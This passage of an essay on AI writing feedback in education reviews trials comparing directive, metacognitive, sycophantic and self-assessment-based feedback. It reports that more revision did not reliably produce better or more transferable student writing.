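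The published example shows feedback on a student's multiple-choice question about web design. The directive version gives a reworded question and new wrong answers, all of which the student could paste in. The metacognitive version prompts the student to consider whether the question would make sense to someone who hadn't read the options.

Hybrid feedback prompted the most revisions, but all three groups produced work of similar quality and were similarly confident in it. If the other directive comments were like the one published, then copyable text didn't produce noticeably better work even in the short term. However, the students were writing study materials such as quiz questions and flip cards, where a pasted sentence matters less than it would in an essay. Alsaiari and colleagues measured the quality of work students revised with the feedback, so the result can't show which kind would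 help them write on their own.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had participants revise short pieces of writing with an AI that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left at its default. Those with the objective version added an average of 14.65 words, while the other groups added between 6.69 and 8.88. Writing improved in every group, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, but final quality didn't differ significantly between groups (*p* = 0.959). The estimates were imprecise, so a small benefit from objective feedback is still possible. The six to eight extra words may also be too few for a grader to notice.

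In both experiments, the feedback that led to the most revision didn't lead to detectably better writing. A developer who evaluates a feedback tool by counting edits or accepted suggestions could easily mistake more revision for better writing.

### Writing later without AI

Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, comes closest to testing whether feedback makes students better writers. The trial randomly assigned each of 48 sections of first-year biology, chemistry and physics courses at four universities to one of four kinds of feedback. Students wrote and revised three scientific arguments of a few hundred words each. In the tenth week, at least a week after the last revision, they wrote another argument on a new topic, under supervision and without AI or the internet.

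Raters scored claims, evidence, reasoning and the treatment of limitations or alternative explanations, for a total between 4 and 16. The table gives the adjusted averages.

| Group | What students did between draft and revision | Improvement in the draft | Score on the later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Exchanged comments with classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| Direct | Read GPT-5's feedback | 3.41 | 11.46 |
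| Reflective | Assessed their own draft, then read GPT-5's feedback | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Hybrid | Assessed their own draft, exchanged comments with classmates, read GPT-5's feedback and explained which suggestions they took | 4.31 | 12.88 |

The direct group improved its drafts more than the peer group did (*d* = 0.25) but scored slightly lower on the later task, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The revised drafts therefore favor giving students GPT-5's feedback straight away, but the later task scores give no reason to prefer it to comments from classmates.

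On the later task, the reflective group scored 1.15 points higher than the direct group (*d* = 0.39), and the hybrid group scored 1.42 points higher than the direct group (*d* = 0.48). Ates's *p*-values are supposed to be corrected for multiple comparisons but look uncorrected. These two differences are large enough to be significant with or without the correction.

All three AI groups got feedback from the same prompt design, so "direct" doesn't mean directive here. The prompt told GPT-5 to identify weaknesses, suggest revisions and ask follow-up questions, and not to rewrite the whole answer. The groups differed in the work students did around the feedback. The trial is therefore good evidence for self-assessment before AI feedback, but it doesn't show whether the comments should be questions or instructions.

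The reflective and hybrid groups also spent more time on their drafts, as Ates acknowledges, and the extra time by itself might have helped. Self-assessment may also have taught students the rubric that raters later used to score them. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because students in the peer group used the same rubric on classmates' drafts and still scored lower than the reflective group. The trial had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much any of the four methods taught students in absolute terms.

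The direct group's disadvantage was greatest among students who began with weaker skills in using feedback. This result was exploratory (*p* = 0.037) and could be a fluke. If it holds up, it complicates the argument that struggling students should simply be told what to do. They may need both plain instruction about rules they don't know and practice in judging their own work before anyone else does.

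None of these trials compared directive with non-directive comments and then tested students on later writing without help. Alsaiari and colleagues varied the comments but did not set a later unaided task, while Ates set one but kept the prompt design the same. A trial that did both would randomly assign students to directive or non-directive critiques of the same issues in their essays, keep the time equal, and collect a new essay some weeks later. It would need roughly 390 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect Meyer and colleagues found on revision, and more students if it randomized whole classes.

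Self-assessment is easier to adopt in the meantime, because a tool can prompt students for it without changing its comments. Writor already prompts students for any concerns before it processes the draft, though it proposes the goals itself. It could instead show students the assignment's criteria, prompt them to name their draft's weakest point, and show its critiques only after they answer.
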